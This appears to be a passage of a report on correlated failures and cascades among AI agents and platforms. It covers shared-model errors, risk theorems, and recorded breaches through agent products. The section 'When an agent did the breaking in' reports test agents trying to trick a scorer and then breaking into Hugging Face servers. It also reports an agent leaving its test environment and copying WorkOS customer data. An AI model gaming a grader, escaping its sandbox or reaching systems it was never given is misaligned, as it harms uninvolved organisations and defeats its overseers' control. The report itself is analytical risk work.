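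Crosignani and colleagues identified eight large public companies that the malware hit directly, including the shipping company Maersk, FedEx and the drug maker Merck. They used a database of business relationships to find 233 customers of these companies, and compared them with similar firms that had no link to the victims. In their main comparison, the customers' yearly operating profits fell by 1.3% of their assets, about a quarter of the typical firm's profit. Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, which they call a conservative estimate. The eight companies reported losses of $1.8 billion, so about four-fifths of the measured damage fell on their customers.

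But the damage doesn't seem to have gone much further. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the customers' own customers, or on the victims' suppliers. The affected customers drew on their cash and borrowed more from banks, at higher interest rates, and didn't cut jobs or investment. In the contagion model's terms, the damage spread very widely at the first step, and any further spread was too small to detect. Small losses across thousands of firms could still have gone unnoticed. The study also covers mostly large, listed companies in good economic times, and a small firm without a credit line might have passed on much more of the harm.

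Customers with one to four suppliers in the victim's industry lost profits equal to 2.9% of their assets, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. Losses also tended to be larger when the victim made specialised products that are hard to replace. This is fairly direct evidence that extra connections can protect a firm from an outage, but not proof. The comparison controls for size, industry and country, but firms with many suppliers may be better managed in other ways. The customers seem to have drawn the same conclusion, since within six months they had formed 13% to 15% more new relationships with suppliers in the victims' industries than comparable firms had. In the following year, they were also more likely to drop the supplier that had failed.

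The victims also show how much people can do without their computers. Maersk spent ten days reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, but its volume fell by only 20% because staff handled the rest by hand. At the FedEx subsidiary TNT, staff were still using manual processes six weeks after the attack, and customers were still waiting for deliveries and invoices. Both companies had employees who knew the work. A firm that had given the same jobs to agents some years earlier might not have enough of those employees to move 80% of its cargo by hand.

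Like the customers with many suppliers, a firm that uses agents could keep a second platform ready. The benefit depends on what the two platforms have in common. If each is down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be down together only 0.01% of the time. If half of each platform's downtime comes from the same cloud provider, both will be down together about 0.5% of the time, so the second platform would remove only about half of the firm's downtime. The firm may not discover the shared provider until both platforms fail together, since customers often don't know which cloud a platform runs on.

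## How agents built on the same model fail together

Two platforms that use different cloud providers can still fail on the same day if both run the same language model. This would be a common-cause failure, like the date bug that put fifty firms' meetings on the wrong days.

Agents can also fail together because they share a prompt template or a tool. Many firms start from the same prompt template, a set of standing instructions for an agent. If a popular template for invoice agents says to read a plain "$" as US dollars, every firm that uses it will misread some Canadian invoices. A shared currency tool that starts returning last year's rates would cause similar errors. An update can also introduce a fault into a shared component that has worked for years.

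A firm that uses a second agent to check the first may get little protection if both run on the same base model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that such agents can fail at the same time on the same inputs.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-known failure of this kind involved ordinary software. CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' computers and receives frequent small updates about new threats. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty update for Windows machines. The software tried to read data that wasn't there, which crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world.

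CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Machines that connected later were safe, but many of those that had already crashed kept crashing at every restart, and staff had to repair them by hand. By 25 July, about 97% of the affected software was running again.

The crash did not spread from one machine to another, but many of the losses that followed were dependence failures. Delta Air Lines, for example, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, stranding passengers who had no direct dealings with CrowdStrike.

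### Telling a shared fault from contagion

A shared fault and contagion can look the same from outside, because in both cases many organisations fail within a short time. Nagaraj and Lee warn that investigators can't tell the two apart from totals alone. They need to know which organisations failed, when, and what those organisations had in common.

Timing is often the best clue to whether failures come from a shared fault or from contagion. A shared fault can hit every exposed firm as soon as it arrives, even if the firms have no links to each other. Contagion starts at one or a few firms and, above the threshold, grows in waves.

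A shared fault is harder to distinguish from contagion if it needs a trigger. Suppose 1,000 firms have the same date bug, and each has a 20% chance per day of meeting the date format that triggers it. About 200 firms will fail on the first day, 160 on the second and 128 on the third. The failures are spread over weeks, but the daily number falls from the start, whereas in early contagion it might rise from 2 to 4 to 8. A gradual update can look more like contagion. If a provider sends a faulty version to 1% of its customers on Monday, 10% on Tuesday and everyone on Wednesday, failures will multiply each day even though no firm has infected another. Investigators should therefore compare the dates of the failures with those of the updates.

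Another test is whether repairing the source stops new failures. Withdrawing a faulty update should stop them everywhere, but repairing the first firm in a contagion does little for the others once an attacker has moved on to them. The test doesn't cover recovery, since the machines that CrowdStrike's update had crashed stayed down for days after the company withdrew it.

Some incidents will involve both a shared flaw and a cascading failure. If a flaw in a model makes agents at fifty firms reveal passwords, fixing the model stops further leaks, but an attacker can still use the passwords already stolen to reach the firms' suppliers.

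### Why shared risk does not average away

Nagaraj and Lee's Theorem 2.4 compares risks that agents share with risks that each agent has on its own. The harm that agent *k* causes in some period is

*L*ₖ = *a*ₖ*J* + *ξ*ₖ.

Here *J* is the harm from a shared fault. It equals *M* with probability *f* and is zero otherwise. *a*ₖ measures how exposed the agent is to that fault. The last term, *ξ*ₖ, is the harm from the agent's own mistakes. It averages μ and is independent of the harm from other agents' own mistakes.

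The theorem measures risk by expected shortfall, the average of the worst outcomes. At a level τ of 95%, it is the average of the worst 5%. If the average exposure is 1 and *f* is no more than 1 − τ, then as the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the harm per agent approaches

*Mf*/(1 − τ) + μ.

Without a shared fault, it approaches μ, so in a large enough population even the worst periods are no worse than an average one.

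Nagaraj and Lee illustrate this with numbers that have no units, but it is easier to follow in pounds. Suppose each firm's agent causes £150 of damage in an average week through its own mistakes. In 3% of weeks, a shared fault costs every firm another £1,000. With a very large number of firms, the separate mistakes average out to £150 per firm every week. In a typical run of 100 weeks, three weeks then cost £1,150 per firm and the other 97 cost £150. The worst five weeks are the three with the fault and two ordinary ones, so the expected shortfall is

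(3 × £1,150 + 2 × £150) / 5 = £750.

The average over all weeks is only £180. For smaller numbers of firms, the calculation also needs to know how the separate mistakes vary. If small ones are common and large ones rare (an exponential distribution, which Nagaraj and Lee also use), the results are:

| Number of firms | Average cost per firm in the worst 5% of weeks, no shared fault | The same, with the shared fault |
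|---|---|---|
| 1 | £600 | £980 |
| 10 | £260 | £810 |
| 100 | £180 | £770 |
| 1,000 | £160 | £750 |
| No limit | £150 | £750 |

In the case shown in the middle column, an insurer could cut the cost of a bad week from £600 per firm to £160 by covering 1,000 firms instead of one. With the shared fault, adding firms beyond the first hundred barely reduces the cost per firm.

The £750 depends heavily on the chance of a shared fault. If that chance were 1% instead of 3%, the figure would be £350. Nagaraj and Lee admit that the chance is the hardest number to estimate, because a population of agents may have had only one such event or none. If only half the firms used the faulty model, the figure would also fall, to £450 per firm averaged across all firms.

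### When agents respond to each other

Now suppose the agents respond to each other, so that purchasing agents order extra stock when they see others doing so. Nagaraj and Lee model this by adding λ times the other agents' average harm to each agent's own harm, where λ is between 0 and 1. Each round of responses adds λ times the harm added by the round before. The rounds therefore shrink like the steps of a cascade below the threshold, and an initial £1 of harm per agent grows to £1/(1 − λ).

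If λ is 0.5, all harm doubles, and the £750 becomes £1,500. But responses of constant strength don't create joint failure by themselves. Without a shared fault, they would raise the weekly cost in a large population from £150 to £300, but no week would be worse than the others.

That changes if agents defer to each other more under stress. In Theorem 2.18, every agent can run a different model, and they share no fault. Nagaraj and Lee set λ at 0.1 in normal times and 0.6 in the 3% of periods that are stressful. With those values, a normal week in the example costs each firm £150/0.9 = £167, and a stressful one costs £150/0.4 = £375. The worst 5% of weeks cost £292 on average, compared with £173 for all weeks. Using different models doesn't prevent this, because all the agents still face the same stressful week and respond in the same way.

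Dividing the agents into 16 groups that respond only to their own members would cut the gap between those two figures from about £120 to £23. This works only if the groups have their stressful weeks at different times, which they wouldn't in a market-wide panic.

Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in deference under stress a conjecture, and no experiment has tested it. They suggest repeating existing herding experiments with less time to decide or with conflicting evidence to see whether λ increases.

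### Do AI agents follow the herd?

The main herding experiment so far found that AI agents follow each other less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an earlier study of 32 finance professionals, using four language models instead. (Lee also co-authored the theorems.) The participants traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each received a private signal that was right 70% of the time and could see what earlier traders had done.

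The agents bought on good signals and sold on bad ones in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They ignored their signal, taking the same action whether it was good or bad, in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with around 20% for the professionals. When the agents did ignore their signal, they traded against the crowd.

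The agents acted independently partly because they failed to use the available evidence. In one round, an agent with a bad signal decided to buy after several others had sold and the price had fallen to about 15. It valued the asset at 30 based only on its own signal, although the run of sales suggested that the asset was worthless. A better reasoner would have paid more attention to the other traders, so newer models may be less independent than the ones tested, which date from 2025 or earlier.

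Instructions also made a large difference. After Hansen and Lee told the agents when it was best to follow the crowd, the agents in one version followed it in 47% of all decisions. Following the crowd was the best choice in 82% of decisions, so the agents took more than half of their opportunities. Nagaraj and Lee say such agents leave most of those opportunities unused, which doesn't match these figures. A bank that tunes its agents for profit could therefore end up with a much higher λ than the untuned models have.

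The agents around a model can also affect how it trades. In a laboratory market with six traders, *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that leading models switched from trading on an asset's underlying value to following trends when the other agents followed trends. This shows that λ can change with a model's surroundings, but not that it rises under stress. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, reports that models tend to copy analysts' ratings when they see them, and that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

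### How often different models make the same mistake

Organisations that use models from different companies can still share a fault if those models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but the more accurate models made similar errors even when their makers and designs differed.

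Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which is closer to the case of unconnected organisations. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of this agreement is reasonable, since a poor candidate should rank low with every firm, but a good candidate whom the models misjudge in the same way is also rejected by every firm.

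Comparing models two at a time can understate how often they all fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths questions to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the questions (5.2%), while a calculation from how often each pair failed together predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number of questions, the size of the gap is uncertain.

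Models' errors are much more similar on some tasks than on others. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For Claude and Gemini alone, it was 0.74. The figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. But on a different set of 62 tasks, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, and an average of 0.90 within another group of models. A firm that wants a second model as a check should therefore test the pair on its own work rather than assume that models from different companies make independent errors.

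Mixing models still helps, though less than it would if their errors were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents wrote 48 versions of the same program, each run on a million test inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. But taking the majority answer of three versions cut average failures from 387 to 131. Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and a 1986 experiment with human programmers also found joint failures. Using a different model therefore won't remove the part of the shared risk that comes from the instructions.

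A majority vote is much less useful to a firm that already knows which model is best. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84% on legal questions, while the best single model scored 91%. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models and found no combination that beat the best one.

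Agents that think alike can also be beneficial. In the simulated market in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), prices followed an asset's true value more closely as AI agents replaced traders who acted at random. But a shared news feed can make agents fail together, just as a shared model can. The researchers gave every agent the same false commentary, which said that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower one. When only AI agents were trading, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. Each of the three models tested was vulnerable, so the commentary would probably have misled a mixture of them too.

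### Can a shared model be repaired everywhere at once?

A common model also has an advantage in a crisis, because its provider can fix every customer's agent with one change. If fifty firms used fifty different models, each firm would have to find its own model's faults, and some would take months. People who worry about shared algorithms often compare them to a farm with a single crop, where one disease can destroy the harvest. The analogy fails for repair, since a farmer can't replace a diseased crop overnight, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) cautions against relying on a quick analogy of this kind.

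In Theorem 2.4, faster repair reduces *M*, the harm that each shared fault does. If it cut the cost of a bad week from £1,000 to £100 per firm, the expected shortfall in the earlier example would fall from £750 to £210. That reduction could easily outweigh the benefit of using several models that take longer to fix, but adding more firms still wouldn't average out the remaining shared risk.

The reply is probably stronger for AI models than it was for CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's faulty update disabled the machines that needed the repair. Most firms reach a language model over the internet, so its provider can switch them back to an earlier version without touching their computers. Firms that run their own copy of a model would still have to replace it themselves.

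A channel that can deliver a repair to everyone within an hour can deliver a fault just as fast. Nagaraj and Lee recommend releasing updates in stages, so that a bad one reaches few agents before somebody notices. A provider could release new versions slowly and reserve the fast channel for restoring old ones. After its faulty update in July 2024, CrowdStrike said it would start staging updates of that type.

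Fast repair also depends on somebody noticing the fault. A crash is obvious, but an agent that misreads Canadian invoices produces a normal-looking payment. If a firm compares its results with a competitor's, the two may agree because both contain the same error. Correcting the model doesn't undo the payments already made, and some of those may be impossible to reverse.

Going back to an earlier version of the model works only if that version didn't have the error. If the error dates from the model's original training, the provider may need weeks to train it out. If models from several companies learned the same error from similar data, no single provider can fix it in all of them.

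## What recorded incidents show

Public accounts of break-ins give some idea of how far a failure travels between organisations, although none has enough detail to calculate β. We can compare the cases by asking what access the first node held, how many organisations the failure reached at each step, whether the victims passed it on, how long it lasted and what ended it. In most cases involving agent products, attackers stole credentials the product held, and the agent did nothing unusual. In a few other cases, an agent carried out the break-in.

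### One chat agent's tokens

Drift is a chat agent that talks to visitors on companies' websites. Its owner, the sales software company Salesloft, stored tokens that gave Drift access to its clients' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker used those tokens to export data from numerous companies from as early as 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August.

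Other tokens stayed valid for longer. Salesloft first said that clients who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, investigators confirmed that the attacker had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August, and Google revoked those tokens as well.

Google's analysts estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, so 700 clients is a realistic number for the platform in the earlier count of pairs.

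The attacker seems to have wanted access to more systems. Larsen and colleagues judge that the main aim was to collect credentials, because the attacker searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud keys. Such records often contain them because customers paste logins into support requests. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 tokens for its own service in the stolen data, replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had used them.

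The Drift theft may have led to a further breach through another victim, Gainsight. Gainsight sells software for managing customer relationships and held tokens for its clients' Salesforce accounts. In November 2025, attackers misused those tokens, and Google counted more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts. The hacking group ShinyHunters said it had used material from the Drift theft to get into Gainsight. This is a criminal group's own claim, but it is consistent with what the Drift attacker was searching for.

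### From one employee's agent to another company's customers

The break-in at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, began at a company that Vercel had never hired. Context.ai offered an AI office assistant that anyone could sign up for. At least one Vercel employee did so with a work account and chose "Allow All" on the consent screen, according to Context.ai's statement in The Hacker News (2026). Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) sets out what happened next:

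1. In about February 2026, malware on a Context.ai employee's computer stole work logins.
2. In March, the attacker used them to enter Context.ai's cloud systems and copy its users' tokens.
3. One of the tokens opened the Vercel employee's Google account.
4. From there the attacker got into Vercel's internal systems and read environment variables belonging to some of its customers. Environment variables are settings where developers often store the passwords and keys their programs use.
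5. On 10 April, OpenAI warned a Vercel customer that one of its keys had leaked. The customer said it had stored that key only at Vercel.

Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April and told the affected customers to replace their credentials. Context.ai had noticed the attacker in March and blocked access to its cloud systems, but it didn't realise that the attacker already had the tokens, which kept working after the original break-in was over.

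The failure therefore spread from Context.ai to Vercel, and from Vercel to a "limited subset" of its customers. The leaked OpenAI key would be a further link, but only one customer has reported it. TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* quotes Vercel as saying that the initial theft potentially affected hundreds of Context.ai's users across many organisations. Nobody has published how many of those organisations the attacker entered.

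### Two compromises of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that sends a firm's requests to different AI models. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026, both times to plant malware in the package that users download.

G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) reports that the hacking group TeamPCP reached LiteLLM in March by first tampering with the updates of a security scanner that LiteLLM used. Future AGI's *LiteLLM Compromised* dates the attack on the scanner, Trivy, to 19 March, an attack on a second tool, KICS, to 23 March, and the attack on LiteLLM to 24 March. Future AGI sells a gateway that competes with LiteLLM. It seems clear that the Trivy attack led to the one on LiteLLM, but the KICS attack may have been an offshoot that played no part in it.

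The infected LiteLLM packages were online for only about 40 minutes, but hundreds of thousands of systems may have downloaded them in that time. The packages collected cloud credentials and other keys. Many victims had never chosen to use LiteLLM, because other packages install it automatically (HackerNoon, 2026).

The October attack started with an experimental platform on which the company ran agents that proposed changes to its code (Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*). The platform needed a token for GitHub, where the company stores that code, and somebody had given it the organisation owner's token. On 27 May, an employee accidentally published the platform's master key. The company noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it.

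The key still worked on 10 October, 136 days later, when an attacker used it to take the owner's token. With that token the attacker stole two engineers' tokens and, on 21 October, used all this access to publish an infected version of LiteLLM. The chain of credentials was long, but every step up to the release took place inside a single company.

The infected version went online at 11:39 UTC. A researcher at another company reported it at 12:06, and the Python Package Index, the public store for such packages, blocked it at 13:23, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). Copies on other download sites stayed available for about an hour longer.

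Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the release was downloaded about 49,000 times. The number of organisations that downloaded it is probably much lower, since a firm's automated systems may download the same package many times a day. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could run. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

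### A worm for comparison

In September 2025, a worm (malware that copies itself) called Shai-Hulud spread over many steps through npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for credentials. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it added itself to other packages the developer maintained and published them. Developers who installed those packages could then pass it on.

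The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 infected packages. GitHub, which runs npm, removed them and blocked uploads that contained the worm's code. A new version of the worm spread through hundreds more packages in November.

Shai-Hulud could keep spreading without agents because nobody had to decide what to do with each stolen token, and because many victims were publishers with users of their own. After the Drift theft, by contrast, an attacker had to search the stolen records for something useful, and most victims probably held few credentials that would give access to hundreds of other organisations.

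### Autumn 2026

The widest case of the autumn involved ordinary software from ConnectWise, which makes tools for managing companies' computers. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) reports that in October a group aligned with the Chinese government took control of several of ConnectWise's cloud application identities, the accounts that its programs use to log in to customers' systems. One of them belonged to a backup product.

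Microsoft said the ConnectWise supply-chain attack reached more than 2,250 tenants (a tenant is one organisation's section of a cloud service such as Microsoft 365), at a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*). At that rate, trying each tenant once would take about 47 seconds.

An organisation that the group reached was not necessarily broken into. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, quotes Microsoft as saying that most of the group's targeting failed, although it gained lasting privileged access at many organisations. The statement covers a campaign that had been running since September, so it doesn't give a success rate for ConnectWise's customers. In several attacks, the group gained privileged access less than three hours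 after first targeting the organisation.

The attackers used ARTEX, an open-source system in which AI agents carry out the steps of a break-in. It isn't clear how much the agents decided for themselves. The security company Huntress reports in *AI, Scripts, Operator* that its data are consistent with a person steering scripted tools. A simple script can also make 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, so the speed alone is weak evidence of AI.

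Northflank, which hosts applications, was one of two smaller platforms broken into within days of each other. On 30 October, it told customers to assume that an attacker had decrypted all their environment variables. Some customers then reported that strangers were using their AI keys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). Northflank's engineers changed the network settings 19 minutes after the first alert, but the company had not said how the attacker got in or how many customers the breach affected.

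On 1 November, Trigger.dev, a service for running background tasks and agents, disclosed that an attacker had read the environment variables of some of its client organisations. *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026) says the company had blocked the attacker's method, but doesn't say how many organisations were affected.

The two incidents look alike, and *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes both as part of a series of attacks in which hackers collect AI access tokens. The incidents could share an attacker or a flaw, or be unrelated.

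### When an agent did the breaking in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a cybersecurity test and were trying to learn how its automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. About 700 of the 1,200 agents that had been exchanging messages took part, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI also reported limited use of four accounts on outside services, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

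Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, two days after they had entered its live systems, and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July as a worried customer. It discovered that its own agents were responsible after an alert on its systems on 19 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face for help in cancelling the stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already cancelled them. The Record reports that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or software. Such tampering could have spread the failure to its users.

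WorkOS, which supplies login systems to other software companies, had a similar but smaller incident. A security researcher was running tests with ARTEX when an agent left its test environment. The agent found an internal WorkOS tool on the public internet and got in with a predictable password. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) dates the first access to 25 October and the bulk copying of customer records to 30 October. An employee noticed heavy use of a connected system that day, and the company took the tool offline. The researcher came forward after reading the public notice and confirmed having deleted the data.

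These agents reached organisations that nobody had given them access to. OpenAI had no credential for Hugging Face's servers, and the researcher had none for WorkOS, so a map of approved credentials would have shown no path between the organisations. In the Drift case, by contrast, a list of Drift's clients would have been a good guide to who was at risk.

The incident with the 700 agents is also a rare example of harmful messages spreading outside a planned experiment. The agents joined the attack gradually, after others had posted about it. But the share that took part, 58%, doesn't measure the chance *p* that an agent acts on a harmful message, because all the agents faced the same kind of test and some might have tried the same thing alone. They also shared an operator, so the incident doesn't show that such messages pass easily between different firms' agents.

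### The cases side by side

| Case | What the first node held | Reached at each step | Did victims pass it on? | How long, and what ended it | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Tokens for clients' Salesforce, email and other accounts | Drift, then more than 700 organisations potentially | Perhaps Gainsight, to more than 200 Salesforce accounts | 12 days, until Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the Salesforce tokens | Hub with many clients, little onward spread |
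| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Developers' rights to publish packages | More than 500 packages, over an unknown number of steps | Yes, automatically | Days, until npm removed the packages; a new version came in November | Contagion above the threshold |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A security scanner's update channel | Scanner, LiteLLM, then possibly hundreds of thousands of systems | The scanner and LiteLLM did; not known after that | 5 days from scanner to LiteLLM, then about 40 minutes online until discovery | Short chain ending in a hub |
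| Context.ai and Vercel, spring 2026 | Tokens of hundreds of users | Context.ai, Vercel and potentially others, then some of Vercel's customers | Vercel did; one customer reported a leaked key | About two months, until Vercel's investigation and new credentials | Platform to client, where the client is also a platform |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | A GitHub token with the owner's rights | LiteLLM, then about 49,000 downloads | The attacker tried stolen logins; no confirmed breach | 11 days from entry to release, then under two hours until the package store blocked it | Hub with many users |
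| ConnectWise, October 2026 | Identities of several cloud applications | ConnectWise, then attempts at more than 2,250 tenants | Not known | Full length not known; ConnectWise suspended its backup service | Hub with many clients |
| Northflank, October 2026 | Customers' stored keys | Northflank, then an unknown number of customers | Attackers misused some AI keys | Start not known; network changes and new keys | Hub with many clients |
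| Trigger.dev, November 2026 | Clients' stored keys | Trigger.dev, then some of its clients | Not known | Length not known; Trigger.dev blocked the method | Hub with many clients |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | No approved access to the victims | Hugging Face and four accounts on outside services | No sign of it | Two days in live systems, until Hugging Face cut access | Messages within one operator, then a short spread outside |
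| WorkOS, October 2026 | No approved access to the victim | WorkOS only | No sign of it | Five days, until WorkOS took the tool offline | Single break-in, no cascade |

In cascades through agent products so far, a platform holding other organisations' credentials fails and exposes many of its clients at once, after which the spread mostly stops or becomes too small to see. Shai-Hulud is the only case here that clearly kept spreading on its own, and it spread through software packages. The ConnectWise case exposed many clients at once, as Drift did, although the stolen identities belonged to a backup product. This supports the view that a platform's size matters more than whether it runs AI.

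This pattern fits the two-sided network of platforms and clients, where the hard step is getting from a client into another platform. The failures that spread further did so because a victim served many others. Vercel and Gainsight had customers of their own, and LiteLLM had thousands of users. A dentist whose calendar token leaks normally can't pass the failure to that many others.

In the Drift incident, about 700 victims led to about 200 more, or very roughly 0.29 each, if ShinyHunters told the truth about Gainsight and no other victim passed the failure on. That is well below the threshold of 1, but all of the roughly 200 came through Gainsight. With three more victims like it, the second step would have reached about 800 organisations, more than the first. An average from one incident is therefore a poor guide to the next, where the attacker might find a few more hubs among the victims.

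Cascades may also stay short because attackers get what they want early. The LiteLLM attacker apparently wanted to run AI models at someone else's expense, and one working key may be enough for that. The Drift attacker wanted more credentials, so a similar theft could spread further if the attacker had better tools for searching the stolen data. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, quoted by The Hacker News, expects more such cases because many AI companies hold broad permissions from many clients before they have mature security. His company sells products for managing those permissions, but Drift and Context.ai both fit his description of a small vendor whose stolen tokens give access to much larger companies.

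### Why the public cases may mislead

Only disclosed incidents can appear in a comparison like this, and wide cascades are more likely to be disclosed than long ones. When 700 organisations are at risk, somebody will almost certainly disclose it. A long chain becomes fully known only if each victim notices the break-in, works out where it came from and makes that public. If each victim had a 30% chance of doing so (an invented figure), a chain of three links would be fully disclosed only about 3% of the time. The rest would look like shorter chains or separate incidents.

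Some evidence suggests that such gaps exist. Context.ai didn't know about the stolen tokens until Vercel investigated. When Vercel widened its search, it found other compromised customer accounts that seemed unrelated to Context.ai. According to TechNadu, Vercel believes those compromises didn't begin on its own systems. Without the wider search, those compromises might never have become public. The evidence for short cascades is therefore weaker than the evidence for wide ones.

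The widths, however, are probably too large, because "potentially affected" usually means that an attacker could have used a credential, whether or not anyone did. The counts also use different units: organisations for Drift, downloads for LiteLLM and tenants for ConnectWise. The LiteLLM figure is 70 times the Drift figure, but that does not mean the October LiteLLM attack was 70 times as large. Similarly, the estimated ratio of 0.29 is meaningful only if both numbers count the same thing. If only a tenth of the 700 organisations had lost data in Drift, but all 200 accounts linked to Gainsight were real victims, the ratio would rise to 2.9, although Drift would still have been a wide cascade.

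Early accounts can also be badly wrong. Trend Micro first reported that the Vercel attack began in June 2024 and exposed customers' secrets much more broadly than it did, then corrected both claims. LiteLLM also withdrew some claims from its first updates. Accounts of the cases from late October and November 2026 are the most likely to change.

Nearly all of these incidents were thefts of data or credentials, so they are poor evidence about cascades that stop organisations from working. Where services did stop, the cause was often an effort to contain the attack. Salesforce removed Drift from its app store, ConnectWise suspended its backup service, and the Python Package Index temporarily blocked every version of LiteLLM in March, including the safe ones. Firms that relied on these products lost them even if no attacker had touched their systems, which is a dependence failure like an ordinary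 outage. The published victim counts exclude these firms.

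## Segmentation and the protection of hubs

In most of the recorded incidents, failure spread widely in one step from a company that held credentials for many other organisations. The two main ways to change a network so that a break-in reaches fewer organisations are to divide it into parts and to concentrate on protecting its hubs.

### Dividing the network

In the random network behind the threshold formula, a large outbreak reaches a share *S* of all agents. Nagaraj and Lee show that dividing the network into *m* equal, isolated parts lowers this to *S*/*m* for an outbreak that starts at one point, because the outbreak still reaches a share *S* of the part where it starts but can't spread to the others. In their simulation of 4,000 agents at β = 2, a large outbreak reached 80% of agents in the undivided network, 20% with four parts and 5% with sixteen.

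Dividing the network doesn't protect the segment where the break-in happens. At β = 1.5, a large outbreak still reaches 58% of the agents in that segment, and a break-in at a random agent still has a 58% chance of becoming a large outbreak.

*S*/*m* is a cautious figure because it assumes that agents replace the links they lose with new ones inside their own part. If they didn't, cutting a random network into ten equal parts would remove about 90% of its links. A β of 1.5 would then fall to 0.15, which would prevent large outbreaks, but most agents could no longer reach the systems they work with.

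### Attackers with several starting points

The *S*/*m* limit applies to each starting point separately. An attacker who starts in three parts can reach three times as many agents, and one who starts in every part can cause an outbreak as large as in the undivided network. Suppose a network has 10,000 agents in ten equal parts, and β is 1.5. A large outbreak reaches about 583 agents if it starts in one part, 1,750 if it starts in three and 5,830 if it starts in all ten. An attacker who broke into random agents in each part until an outbreak took off would need only about 17 break-ins to cover all ten parts.

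Automation makes this kind of attack realistic, as the rapid attempts on more than 2,000 organisations in the ConnectWise case suggest.

The benefit of dividing a network therefore depends on whether getting into one part makes it easier to get into the others. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of stealing any given administrator's login. If the same login opens all ten parts, the attacker has a 20% chance of reaching all 5,830 agents. If each part has its own administrator and the thefts are independent, the attacker gets into two parts on average and reaches about 1,170 agents. The average loss is the same, but the chance of losing all ten parts falls from 20% to about one in ten million.

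Nagaraj and Lee recommend giving each part its own credentials, login system and software suppliers. Separate suppliers may be the hardest to arrange, because firms in every part will want to use the same popular packages. The infected version of LiteLLM would have entered any part where somebody installed it, however well the parts were protected from each other.

### Small leaks between parts

Few real networks have completely sealed parts. In the example with 10,000 agents, suppose that each failed agent causes an average of 0.005 failures in other parts (an invented figure). Then:

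1. A large outbreak in the first part reaches 583 agents.
2. These cause 583 × 0.005 = 2.9 failures in other parts.
3. Each of those has a 58% chance of starting a large outbreak where it lands, so the first part leads to about 1.7 further large outbreaks.

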